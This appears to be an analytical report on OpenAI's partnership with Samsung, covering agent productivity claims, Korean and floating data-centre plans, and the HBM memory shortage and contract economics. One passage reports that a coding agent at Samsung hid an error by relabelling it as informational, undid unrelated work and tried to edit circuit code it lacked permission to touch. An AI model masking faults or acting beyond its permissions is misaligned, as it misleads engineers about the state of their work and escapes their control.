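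One of his figures was that Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that OpenAI's business customers generated with ChatGPT and Codex, as 이 reports. He took it from OpenAI's own June report on business use. An agent produces many tokens because it writes code, tests it and tries again. If, hypothetically, an ordinary ChatGPT answer took 500 tokens and a Codex task took 20,000, Codex could produce 64% of the tokens while handling only about 4% of the requests. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people use Codex, and it doesn't measure the quality of the output.

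Ho also compared how intensively companies used agents. The gap between the top tenth and the middle group widened from 2.6 times to more than 8.3 times by June. He took this as a sign that early investors were gaining an advantage over their competitors. But OpenAI had ranked the companies by usage per active user, so the top group used more by definition. To show a competitive advantage, OpenAI would have to compare the companies' costs, sales or product quality.

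The promise of four times as much work seems to come from OpenAI's research organisation. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Ho added the human's own day to that figure and concluded that one engineer was doing the work of about four.

This sum treats an hour of an agent's running time as equal to an hour of human work, and it assumes that directing and checking the agents takes no time. A fuller version would be:

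output = (1 − c) + 3.1 × u

Here c is the share of the day the engineer spends supervising agents, and u is the number of hours of human work that an hour of agent time replaces. Ho's conclusion requires c to be 0 and u to be 1, which gives 4.1. If supervision takes a quarter of the day and an hour of agent time replaces 20 minutes of human work, the result is about 1.8. An agent can also work faster than a person, so u could be above 1 for some tasks. The measurement of 3.1 workdays doesn't show which of these cases is typical.

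OpenAI's researchers are also unusual because they know the models better than almost anyone, and much of their work is programming, where a test can often show whether the result is correct. A Samsung employee who negotiates with suppliers or plans an advertising campaign has less work of this kind to hand over. Ho said that people must decide when a task is finished and what evidence to accept, and that Samsung's challenge was now to turn access into useful work.

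### Results from Samsung and from independent studies

The most detailed results from Samsung come from its use of Claude Code. Jeong (2026) reports in *Samsung accelerates SoC design in South Korea with Claude, narrowing Qualcomm gap* that System LSI expected a verification task for a custom system-on-chip to take more than a month but finished it in two days. Verification means checking a chip design for errors before manufacture, and a system-on-chip combines a processor and other functions on one piece of silicon.

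The circuit code for the memory controller had not arrived on time. Claude Code helped the engineers build a virtual test environment with placeholders for the missing parts, so they could start looking for errors before the design was complete, according to TechSpot. In another case, an engineer in their second year on the job used the tool to build models of USB devices and adapt an Android driver in one day, a task for which Samsung would normally allow about a month.

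The agent also made serious mistakes. It once relabelled an error as an informational message, which removed the warning but left the fault in place. When asked to reverse one feature, it also undid unrelated work the team had finished. It tried to change circuit code it had no permission to touch. Samsung's engineers therefore check everything it produces before it can affect a wider design, as TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design* reports.

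These examples are better evidence than user numbers because they describe real work and how long it took, but they are still weak evidence of the average benefit. The newspaper report covers a few striking successes, not a representative sample of tasks. It compares the time taken with the time Samsung expected, and nobody did the same task without AI. Samsung internally recorded the verification project as a 15-fold gain, which is 30 days divided by two. It is unclear whether the two days include the engineers' checks.

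They also aren't direct evidence about OpenAI's products. Codex does similar work and might achieve similar results, but neither Samsung nor OpenAI has given a comparable example of time saved with ChatGPT or Codex at Samsung. Samsung said it had tested how effective the services were in the spring trial, but the only outcome it announced was that DX would adopt all three.

Independent research gives reason to distrust estimates of time saved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an American research group. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

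Those programmers used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than the agents Samsung has now. In February 2026, METR reported signs that newer tools did speed programmers up, but it could not measure the effect reliably, partly because many participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. This suggests they found the tools valuable, and it probably led METR to underestimate the benefit.

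Early evidence on office work in general showed modest gains. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. Chatbot users reported saving roughly 3% of their working time on average, and the study found no significant effect on their pay or hours. It covers chatbots in 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, so Samsung may well do better, but fourfold gains across a whole workforce would still be far larger than those in the study.

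Ho sensibly recommended testing an agent on one clearly limited task in a 90-day pilot and judging it by time, quality, staff effort and cost. Samsung would also need a comparison group doing the same task without the agent, or at least careful measurements from before the pilot. It already uses three competing services, so it could give each to a different team and learn whether Codex is worth more to it than Claude Code.

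## The planned data centres in Korea and at sea

The 2025 letter of intent also covers data centres. Samsung SDS would help design, build and run them for Stargate. It already runs five in Korea and is one of several Korean partners OpenAI picked, according to 이's *삼성SDS, 오픈AI와 파트너십…'스타게이트' 데이터센터 협력한다*. Samsung C&T and Samsung Heavy Industries would develop floating data centres, and Samsung said they would also look into floating power plants and control centres. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Samsung had not announced the start of construction on any of these projects.

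### Two sites of 20 megawatts

Kim Yong-beom, the presidential adviser, first gave the sizes of the planned data centres in October 2025. OpenAI would build a 20-megawatt centre with Samsung in Pohang, on the south-east coast, and another of the same size with SK in South Jeolla, in the south-west. Son (2025), in *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea*, describes these agreements as tentative and says the government persuaded OpenAI to choose remote regions.

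Twenty megawatts is small for an AI data centre. It would run about 16,000 Jalapeño chips at 1.25 kilowatts each. Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy 65 times as much power in Jalapeños in 2027 alone. Samsung could make the HBM for 16,000 chips from about 6,000 wafers, which is less than 1% of one month's wafers at a rate of 900,000 a month. The Korean sites therefore add almost nothing to OpenAI's demand for memory.

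SK Telecom (2026), which is planning up to 15 gigawatts of its own data centres, estimates that a typical gigawatt costs about 70 trillion won. At that rate, a 20-megawatt site would still cost 1.4 trillion won, or about $1 billion.

In February 2026, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom were preparing to start building the data centres in March. However, Samsung SDS declined to comment and SK Telecom was still reviewing the timing, according to Kim and Jin's *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK* reported that an OpenAI official said the start was still under discussion. Seven months later, Harrison Kim of OpenAI Korea said it was still a little early for an announcement.

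### What is under construction

A data centre is under construction in Pohang, but OpenAI's part in it is unclear. In October 2025, the city welcomed plans for a data centre by OpenAI and Samsung, according to Segye Ilbo's *오픈AI·삼성, 포항에 데이터센터 구축…경북도·포항시 '환영'*. The city also described it as a joint project of OpenAI and the developer NeoAI Cloud, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pohang City Selected as Site for OpenAI and NeoAI Cloud's Global AI*. NeoAI Cloud broke ground on 20 July 2026, with Hyundai Engineering & Construction as the builder. Segye Ilbo's report on the ceremony, *포항시, 2조원 규모 글로벌 AI 데이터센터 첫 삽… AI 산업 거점 도약*, mentions neither OpenAI nor Samsung.

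The developer had its main permits by February and its investors by May, by which time a large Korean cloud company had promised to take about half of the 40 megawatts, according to Asia Today's *포항 AI데이터센터, 2027년 상업운전 돌입…국내 AI 인프라 선점 속도*. Half is 20 megawatts, the size of the centre OpenAI was to build in Pohang. Samsung SDS sells cloud services, so it could be the customer and run OpenAI's models there. But this is a guess based on one matching number, and Korea has several other large cloud companies.

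The cost of the first phase is also uncertain. Asia Today gives 550 billion won, while Segye Ilbo gives 2 trillion. The lower figure could cover only the building, and the higher one the processors as well. Segye Ilbo may instead have mistakenly given the cost of the second phase, which Asia Today puts at 2 trillion won.

Samsung SDS is building a data centre of its own in Gumi, an inland city in the same province. *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026) reports that the centre will serve Samsung companies and outside customers. Outside customers will be able to rent Samsung SDS's GPUs or install their own, according to 조's *삼성SDS, 구미 AI데이터센터 착공…삼성 '영남권 60조 투자' 첫 결실*. OpenAI could become a customer, but Samsung SDS has not said that it will.

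| Project | Size | Companies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Korea, Pohang | 20 MW | OpenAI and Samsung | Under discussion |
| Stargate Korea, South Jeolla | 20 MW | OpenAI and SK | Under discussion |
| NeoAI Cloud, Pohang | 40 MW, with 260 MW more planned | NeoAI Cloud, Hyundai Engineering & Construction | Under construction, due in 2027 |
| Samsung SDS, Gumi | 60 MW, expandable to 120 MW | Samsung SDS | Under construction, due at the end of 2028; 427.3 billion won |

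A consortium led by Samsung SDS also broke ground in August on the National AI Computing Center in Haenam, South Jeolla, as Han (2026) reports in *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War*. The government-backed project is separate from Stargate but in the same province where SK and OpenAI planned theirs.

### Harrison Kim's explanation for the delay

At his September press conference, Harrison Kim said that Stargate Korea was taking longer than expected. 안 quotes him as saying that OpenAI's technology was advancing so fast that the data centre it now needed was somewhat different from the one it had imagined in October 2025, but Kim did not say what had changed.

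OpenAI's hardware had certainly changed. In October 2025, its Jalapeño chip had not yet reached tape-out. By September 2026, OpenAI was planning for 160-kilowatt pairs of racks, and an ordinary server hall would need new power lines and liquid cooling to take them. But other builders went ahead despite the same advances. NeoAI Cloud chose liquid cooling for Pohang, and Samsung SDS is designing Gumi for the very power-hungry racks it expects in future. Changing hardware is a good reason to redraw a plan, but it doesn't explain well why there was nothing to announce six months after the supposed start.

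Grid access is unlikely to have stopped a 20-megawatt centre in Pohang. Large electricity users in Korea must pass an assessment of their effect on the grid, and NeoAI Cloud passed it for 40 megawatts. The province's east coast also generates more than twice as much electricity as it uses, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *포항 AI 데이터센터 6월 착공···5500억원 투입*.

The grid would matter more if OpenAI now wanted a much larger site. NeoAI Cloud has had to apply for a separate assessment for its 260-megawatt second phase. In October 2026, Bae said his ministry wanted to exempt AI data centres of up to 100 megawatts outside the Seoul region, while companies were asking for a higher limit, according to 이's *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보* (2026).

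Money is a more convincing cause. In April 2026, OpenAI paused its Stargate project in Britain. It blamed regulation and energy costs, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also reported that the company was reining in its spending plans before a stock-market listing. Jie describes raising billions for infrastructure as one of Altman's two main challenges when he returned to Korea in October. Korean tax rules don't help either. Bae acknowledged that leased AI data centres get no tax relief.

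ChatGPT had more than 20 million monthly users in Korea in August 2025, according to Son, but OpenAI does not urgently need a local data centre to serve them. It can serve them from abroad because a round trip across the Pacific adds only a fraction of a second to an answer that takes several seconds to write.

Developers are also less sure of finding tenants for very large sites. NeoAI Cloud was still looking for customers for its second phase in May. In October, the energy minister said that companies had been optimistic in estimating how much power their AI data centres would need. The government was considering cutting its forecast by three to four gigawatts, according to 김's *[2026 국감] 기후부, AI 전력수요 검증도 없이 반영했나…실현 가능성 '의문'* (2026).

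As many as half of the data-centre projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to an analysis reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). 정 (2026) reports in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* that power and permit problems have also held up some Stargate sites in the United States.

Harrison Kim's explanation is probably true but incomplete. OpenAI seems to be reconsidering what to build in Korea, a decision that is as much about money as technology. The government's role in choosing the regions helps explain why OpenAI would put other sites first.

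### Inference residency

Harrison Kim also said that OpenAI was talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about "inference residency", which means processing AI requests inside Korea. It goes further than data residency, which usually covers only where a company's data is stored. Under data residency alone, a provider could keep a customer's chat history in Seoul but still send each new prompt to the United States for processing. With inference residency, a server in Korea holds a copy of the model's weights and uses it to generate the answer.

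Processing data in Korea removes one obvious transfer abroad for chipmakers and other companies with protected technology, and makes it easier to show a regulator or customer where confidential material went. Samsung SDS already sells public bodies, defence organisations and manufacturers an AI platform that runs entirely on their own servers, so it knows that some Korean customers will pay for local processing.

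The government, for its part, wants AI computing capacity in the country, and an official at the science ministry said in February that OpenAI would use GPUs located in Korea. OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) likewise recommends that the country build up its own infrastructure and GPU supply while working with foreign AI companies. Tax revenue is a minor reason at this scale. Bae put local taxes at 70 to 90 billion won per gigawatt, so a 20-megawatt centre would bring in less than 2 billion won, or little more than $1 million.

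Running inference in Korea does not give Korea control of the model. OpenAI would still be an American company subject to American courts, and its engineers might need remote access to fix faults. An agent such as Codex could also send information abroad when it uses a foreign website or service. A customer would need contract terms covering these points as well as the server's location.

OpenAI could offer inference residency by renting space in existing Korean data centres instead of building its own. Harrison Kim said he expected OpenAI's models to run on a Korean cloud company's infrastructure one day. Renting would be quicker and cheaper than building a new centre, so it could be part of what changed after October 2025, but Kim did not connect his expectation to that change.

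### How a floating data centre works

A floating data centre is a barge or ship that houses server halls. Samsung had never built one when it signed the letter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, OpenAI join hands to develop floating data centers* (2025).

The main technical attraction is cooling. Liquid flowing past the chips carries their heat to a heat exchanger, where it passes through thin metal walls into water pumped from the sea or river. The walls keep the two liquids apart, so salt and dirt stay out of the servers. According to Blueconomy's *Samsung Heavy punta al primo grande data center galleggiante al mondo*, Samsung Heavy's design uses no drinking water and is quieter because it needs no air chillers or fans.

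Korea JoongAng Daily reports that data centres on land use about 40% of their power for cooling, and that underwater ones could cut total energy use by up to 70%. These figures conflict, because eliminating all the power used for cooling would save only about 40%. The 70% figure probably refers to the energy used for cooling.

Cho Jin-kyun, a professor at Hanbat National University, gives a more believable estimate in Head Topics' *Samsung Heavy expects order for first large floating data centre in Texas*, an edited version of a Bloomberg story. He expects very good water cooling to save more than half of the cooling electricity, or roughly 10% of the total. This can be checked against power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers:

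share of power not used by computers = 1 − 1 ÷ PUE

NeoAI Cloud is aiming for a PUE of 1.25 on land in Pohang, which means 20% of the electricity would go to cooling and other overhead. Halving that overhead would save 10% of the total, in line with Cho's figure. At the global average PUE of 1.56, halving it would save 18%. A floating centre would therefore save less compared with a good new building than with an average old one.

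A 100-megawatt centre would also need nearly five tonnes of cooling water a second if the water warmed by 5°C, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about nine minutes. The design releases no process discharge, according to PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas*, but Cho warns that returning warmer water to a river or the sea could still raise environmental concerns.

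Samsung Heavy's 50-megawatt floating data centre design can run on its own generators or on power from shore, according to Maruccia's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships*. It also needs fibre-optic cables to shore, and these and any power cables must have enough slack to move with the vessel. Moorings hold the vessel in place, and Samsung Heavy is looking for sites in rivers and harbours behind breakwaters, where storms put less strain on them.

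Salt water corrodes metal, and barnacles or jellyfish can block the cooling pipes. Protective coatings can pollute the water. A river site avoids most of the salt, but organisms can still grow in the pipes. Repairs and emergencies are harder to handle on the water than on land, according to TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model*.

In exchange, the owner needs little land and may face less opposition from neighbours. But putting a data centre on water doesn't solve a shortage of electricity. Samsung Heavy considers Malaysia a promising market but sees its limited grid as a constraint. Its American partner, Mousterian, wants to moor the vessels beside existing power plants with capacity that conventional sites cannot reach, according to MarineLink's *Samsung Heavy Industries to Deliver Floating Data Centers in the U.S* (2026).

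### Samsung Heavy's project in Texas

Samsung Heavy's most advanced project is on a river in Texas, where it plans two 50-megawatt units with Mousterian. The companies signed an engineering contract on 22 July 2026 that covers the design down to production drawings. They have not signed a construction contract, which depends on Mousterian finding a tenant. The likely tenant is a large American cloud company that neither has named.

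The American Bureau of Shipping and Lloyd's Register have both approved the 50-megawatt design in principle. Both set technical standards for ships, and approval in principle means they found no basic flaw in the concept. It is not a permit to operate a data centre, so the phrase "regulatory approval" in the headline of Maruccia's article overstates it. Samsung Heavy has shown a model of the vessel and is working with the Greek shipowner Capital Clean Energy Carriers to check how well servers would withstand humidity, salt and vibration.

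Kim Kyung-hee, who heads Samsung Heavy's future business division, says the company could supply a unit in about 12 months, a year less than a comparable building takes in the United States. The shipyard could install the server halls in Korea while workers in the United States prepare the berth. He gave no price, but said that cheaper Korean labour and the shorter schedule could bring the cost roughly level with that of an American data centre on land. The comparison is of little use for Korea, where a data centre on land would also be built with cheaper Korean labour.

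Samsung Heavy aims to have floating data centres on the market by the second quarter of 2028, according to Mediasat's *Samsung aims to build the world's first large floating data center* (2026). With a 12-month build, the company would need an order by about spring 2027. Mousterian's target of more than 1.5 gigawatts within three years is much harder to believe, because it would take 30 units of about 50 megawatts each and nobody yet operates a large floating data centre.

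OpenAI's part in this work is small so far. Samsung Heavy has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google about their technical requirements, which casts doubt on TechRadar's claim that the design is specifically meant for future versions of ChatGPT. Samsung C&T, which was supposed to develop the floating centres with Samsung Heavy and OpenAI, has no announced role in Texas.

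## Altman's October 2026 visit and the memory shortage

Sam Altman landed in South Korea on the evening of Friday 30 October 2026 and left the next afternoon. He met the heads of Samsung's main companies and had lunch with SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won. It was his first visit since he signed the letters of intent a year earlier. He had planned to see Samsung and the Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao in June, but postponed that trip, according to *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* (박, 2026).

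### The meeting in Yongin

Samsung held the meeting on Saturday morning at its management training centre in Yongin. The official theme was "The next 10 years shaped by AI: The Enterprise's Choice". Jun Young-hyun and Roh Tae-moon, who run the chip and consumer-device divisions, attended, according to SBS's *샘 올트먼 '1박 2일 깜짝 방한'…삼성 사장단에 '코덱스 키보드' 선물*. So did Song Yong-ho, the head of the chip division's AI centre, and the presidents of Samsung's battery and electronic-component companies. The 50 or so executives also included some from its financial and biotechnology companies.

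Altman brought Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, and Arvind KC, its head of personnel. The other two members of his delegation, Kiran Mani and Andreas Hartl, run OpenAI's business and its sales in the Asia-Pacific region. Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's chairman, reportedly had no meeting with Altman on his schedule that day.

Altman told the executives that "simply using AI will no longer be enough to secure a sustainable competitive advantage," Jie reports. Companies would need to use it to work faster and make better products than their competitors. He also said he hoped to deepen cooperation with Samsung.

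Altman gave Samsung presidents Codex Micro keypads, the first hardware sold under OpenAI's brand. The $230 device has 13 keys, including one for talking to the agent, and a dial that sets how much the AI reasons, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI CEO's Codex keyboard gift to Samsung presidents draws attention* (2026). Altman said that people who talk to their computers may no longer need a full keyboard.

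The lunch with Chey also included executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom. 박 describes it as the first appointment of the trip, but SBS and Jie put it after the Samsung session. Their order must be right, because Altman arrived on Friday night and spent Saturday morning in Yongin.

### A seminar or a search for memory

Samsung said it organised the event to improve its executives' understanding of AI, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Bloomberg described the purpose as deeper cooperation on memory chips and AI infrastructure, in a story The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI’s Altman meets Samsung executives as chip crunch deepens*. Neither company announced a supply deal, and TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that neither confirmed any discussion of chip prices or investment.

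The seminar was genuine. Samsung's executives had practical AI training beforehand, and the participants included the head of an insurance company, which does not sell memory chips. With 50 people present, it was an unlikely place to negotiate prices. OpenAI's delegation suited the official theme, with a personnel chief to discuss reorganising work and two executives who sell ChatGPT to companies.

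Jun is one of Samsung Electronics' two chief executives and would attend almost any gathering of the group's presidents, so his presence, which TechRadar considers intriguing, is weak evidence of talks about chips. Ho's presence is slightly better evidence, but he had spoken at Samsung's AI forum a month earlier about using agents in engineering, so he was a natural guest at a seminar too.

The SK lunch is harder to explain as management training, because SK hynix is OpenAI's other Korean memory partner. Nobody disclosed what they discussed. Altman had also talked about memory in an episode of the podcast *Cheeky Pint* released two days before the trip, where he called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers. He argued that a data centre can share its memory among many users, while the memory in a laptop is often idle. He also predicted that each memory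 maker would make about $100 billion of free cash flow in a year.

That prediction looks low for Samsung. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 75 trillion won, while its planned investment for the year averages about 21 trillion won a quarter. The difference is 54 trillion won, or roughly $40 billion. Altman therefore had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the people who decide who gets the memory.

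The morning was most likely the seminar Samsung described, and Altman probably used the trip to maintain two relationships he needs. Jun and Ho could have spoken privately about supply, but there is no report that they did. Lee Jae-yong's visit to OpenAI in July may have mattered more for chips, because he and Altman met in person. OpenAI did not disclose the agenda for that meeting. Herald Business' *Samsung's Lee Jae-yong meets OpenAI's Altman at San Francisco HQ* lists HBM and foundry services among the topics the newspaper expected them to discuss.

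### How HBM makes ordinary memory scarce

S&P Global (2026) explains that memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same lines, so each wafer used for one is unavailable for the other. A gigabyte of HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so a shift towards HBM reduces the total memory supply, even though every factory is running at full capacity.

TrendForce expects the three largest makers to raise HBM from 22% of their DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 to 30% a year later. At the end of 2026, HBM should provide about 9 of every 100 gigabytes and ordinary DRAM the other 91. If the number of wafers and the data on each chip stayed the same, the shift would have this effect:

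ordinary DRAM: 91 × 70 ÷ 78 = 81.7

HBM: 9 × 30 ÷ 22 = 12.3

total: 94.0

Ordinary DRAM would fall by 10% and the total by 6%. HBM would make up 13% of the total, which matches TrendForce's forecast for the end of 2027.

DRAM output will still grow because manufacturers are adding wafers and fitting more data onto each one. TrendForce expects output, measured in bits, to rise 24% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027科技產業大預測／DRAM 供給緊張延續 產品開發傾向高頻寬方案*. But it expects server processor shipments to rise by more than 30% and the supply of server DRAM by only about 25%, which would leave slightly less memory for each new server.

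Future HBM will take up even more factory capacity. Kim Jae-june, who runs Samsung's memory sales, told investors that the chips in HBM4E and HBM5 will be larger and need many more metal layers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors*. Fewer chips fit on a wafer when they are larger, and the extra layers add processing steps.

Samsung is spending 76.8 trillion won on its chip division in 2026, 62% more than the year before, and plans another sharp increase in 2027. It still expects the market to remain tight through 2028 because new factories take so long to build, according to The Standard's *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns*. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because worried buyers sign longer contracts. The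 bank BNP Paribas, however, now expects supply and demand to nearly balance by mid-2027, a year earlier than it had thought.

Estimates of the DRAM shortage vary widely. TrendForce put the 2026 shortfall at 1 to 2% of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM*. Industry sources put it at 30 to 40%, according to Krishna's *Samsung's Memory Chip Production Capacity Is Reportedly Booked Until 2029*. SK hynix's head of HBM sales, Kim Ki-tae, said customers were asking for "more than twice the volume we can supply".

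These figures probably measure different things. Kim was speaking about his own company's customers, and in a shortage, buyers often ask for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it. They may also ask two suppliers for the same chips. TrendForce's estimate could understate demand if it leaves out buyers who have already given up because of the price. The shortage is real, but if the supply of HBM doubled, some of it would probably go unsold.

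### Memory prices in 2027

TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027. In *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, 박 (2026) attributes the increase mainly to scarcity and partly to customers moving from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4. HBM4E will follow in the second half of 2027.

A made-up example separates the two effects. Suppose that old HBM costs $1 a gigabit and new HBM costs $2, and that the share of the new type rises from 30% to 80%. The average price then rises from $1.30 to $1.80, or 38%, although neither price has changed. For the average to rise by 121%, both prices would also have to rise by about 60%.

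The actual price increases look larger than in this example. According to IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行*, TrendForce expects HBM4 to rise from $2.05 a gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027, an increase of 46 to 168% for the same product. The middle of that range is about double the 2026 price, so the change in products probably accounts for the smaller part of the 121%.

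Suppliers and customers usually agree on HBM prices once a year, while ordinary DRAM prices change every quarter. HBM contracts for 2026 therefore missed much of the price rise that began in late 2025, and the 2027 contracts include several quarters of increases at once.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip carries 216 gigabytes (1,728 gigabits) of HBM4. That memory costs about $3,500 at the 2026 price and would cost $5,200 to $9,500 in 2027. For a million chips, roughly what Broadcom expects to deploy that year, the increase would be between $1.6 billion and $6 billion.

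Chip designers have begun to cut back on memory. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia had planned stacks of 12 memory chips for its Rubin Ultra processor but is considering stacks of eight, as well as HBM4 instead of HBM4E. Stacks of eight of the same chips would give each processor 256 gigabytes of memory instead of 384. Nvidia could make more processors from the same memory supply, but each could hold fewer users' key-value caches.

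Shorter stacks also cost more per gigabit, because the cost of each stack's single base die is spread over eight memory chips instead of 12. TrendForce expects buyers to pay 10 to 20% more per gigabit for them, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. Cutting a processor's memory by a third would therefore lower its memory cost by only 20 to 27%.

Ordinary DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce forecasts increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 0 to 5% in the last, and its four quarterly forecasts add up to a rise of 8 to 31% over the year. BNP Paribas thinks memory prices could start falling as early as mid-2027, so a buyer who signs a five-year contract now may be signing close to the peak.

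Memory's share of data-centre costs is less clear. Bloomberg puts it at roughly a third, while TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will make up 47% of the big cloud companies' investment in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 68% figure is hard to believe because, even with the 50% growth in total investment that TrendForce expects in 2027, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would have to fall by about 9% in a record year for AI construction.

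### Whether OpenAI's letters set off the shortage

The timing of OpenAI's deals makes it easy to blame the company for the memory shortage. On 1 October 2025, it announced letters of intent that appeared to cover 40% of the world's DRAM, and within weeks memory prices were rising much faster than forecasters had expected. On 29 October, TrendForce raised its forecast for the quarter's increase in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23% (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025).

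But the market had already turned in sellers' favor. Buyers still had more bargaining power in May 2025, when Nvidia opened talks on its HBM for 2026, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). This began to change quickly in the third quarter, which ended the day before OpenAI signed. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-market site, attributes the change to companies installing AI servers faster than expected. The big cloud companies responded by stocking up on DDR5 and planning their purchases for 2026 and 2027.

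The letters also did not use up any memory, because they contained no orders. Samsung reportedly planned to supply HBM4 for Jalapeño only in the second half of 2026, so those chips could not have caused a shortage in late 2025.

OpenAI could still have worsened the shortage by frightening other buyers. A purchasing manager who read that one customer had reserved 40% of the world's DRAM would want to order early, whether or not the headline was right. TrendForce attributes its October forecast to data-centre expansion by the cloud companies and does not mention the letters. Early ordering of this kind is plausible, but it would have added to a shortage that had already begun.

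### What a long-term contract asks of the buyer

Samsung wants long-term agreements to cover 60 to 70% of its capacity by 2030. SK hynix plans to sell more than half of its output for 2027 and 2028 this way, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts*. The contracts can run for five years, at a fixed price or one that moves within an agreed range.

A price floor is the lowest price a customer will have to pay, however far the market falls, while a ceiling protects the customer by capping the price. Krishna reports that Samsung's existing contracts include floors, and that ceilings and advance payments are still under consideration. According to other reports, some contracts already include advance payments, so the terms probably differ by customer. Peter Lee, a Citi analyst, puts the usual advance at 25 to 30% of the purchase cost and says some customers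 may also have to share the cost of new factories.

Suppose a company agrees to buy 10 million memory modules a year for five years. The price starts at $10 per module and follows the market, but cannot fall below $8. At the starting price, the contract is worth $500 million. The buyer pays 25% of this, or $125 million, on signing, and the supplier deducts $25 million from each year's bill.

If the market price falls to $5 after two years, the buyer still pays $8. That is $3 above the market price on each of the remaining 30 million modules, or $90 million in all. Without the contract, Samsung would bear this loss.

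The advance also costs the buyer money from the start. Interest on the amount Samsung still holds would cost the buyer $37.5 million over the five years at 10%, or $67.5 million at 18%, which is closer to the rate lenders reportedly want for the SB Energy data centre that may house OpenAI's chips.

The buyer can break the contract and lose what remains of the advance, which is $75 million after two years. The table compares the cash it would then need for the remaining 30 million modules, assuming the contract has no other penalty.

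| Market price after two years | Cash needed if the buyer stays | Cash needed if the buyer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $225 million | $300 million |
| $8 | $165 million | $240 million |
| $5.50 | $165 million | $165 million |
| $4 | $165 million | $120 million |

Leaving makes sense only if the price falls below $5.50, 45% under the starting price. The investment bank Goldman Sachs made a similar calculation for Samsung's actual customers. It found that with a 30% advance, a customer would gain by leaving only if DRAM prices over the next two years were 32 to 51% below the bank's forecasts. Memory prices have fallen that far in past downturns, so the contracts strongly discourage customers from leaving but don't guarantee that they will stay.

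They also require the buyer to take the agreed volume. If the company in the example found a way to run its models with half as much memory, it would have to resell the surplus in a falling market. For OpenAI, this risk may be as serious as the price, because its engineers are constantly trying to make inference more efficient.

In return, the buyer knows that the memory will arrive and can plan data centres around it. A company whose buildings sat idle for lack of chips would lose far more than the extra $3 a module.

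### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent about twice that, for an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

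The HBM for a million Jalapeños a year would cost $5.2 to $9.5 billion at the 2027 prices. A five-year contract for that much HBM a year would total $26 to $48 billion, and a 25% advance would be $6.5 to $12 billion. OpenAI would have to pay the advance, roughly as much as it lost in the third quarter, before receiving any memory. It could raise the money from investors or lenders, but it already needs their cash to cover its running costs.

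At these prices, the 900,000 wafers a month in the 2025 announcements would cost far more than OpenAI can afford. If all of them were used for HBM, the memory would cost $150 to $275 billion a year, or three to five and a half times OpenAI's annualised revenue. The total would be different for ordinary DRAM, and lower if prices fall by 2029, as many expect. But a seller with plenty of other customers would not reserve factories for a plan of that size without a very large deposit.

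OpenAI does not have to buy all of its memory directly. Nvidia buys the memory for the processors it sells, and Broadcom may do the same for Jalapeño. Whichever company buys the memory has to make Samsung's advance payments and accept its price floors, while OpenAI pays later, when it buys the finished chips or rents a data centre full of them. This helps OpenAI's cash flow but won't make the memory cheaper, because suppliers include the cost in their prices.

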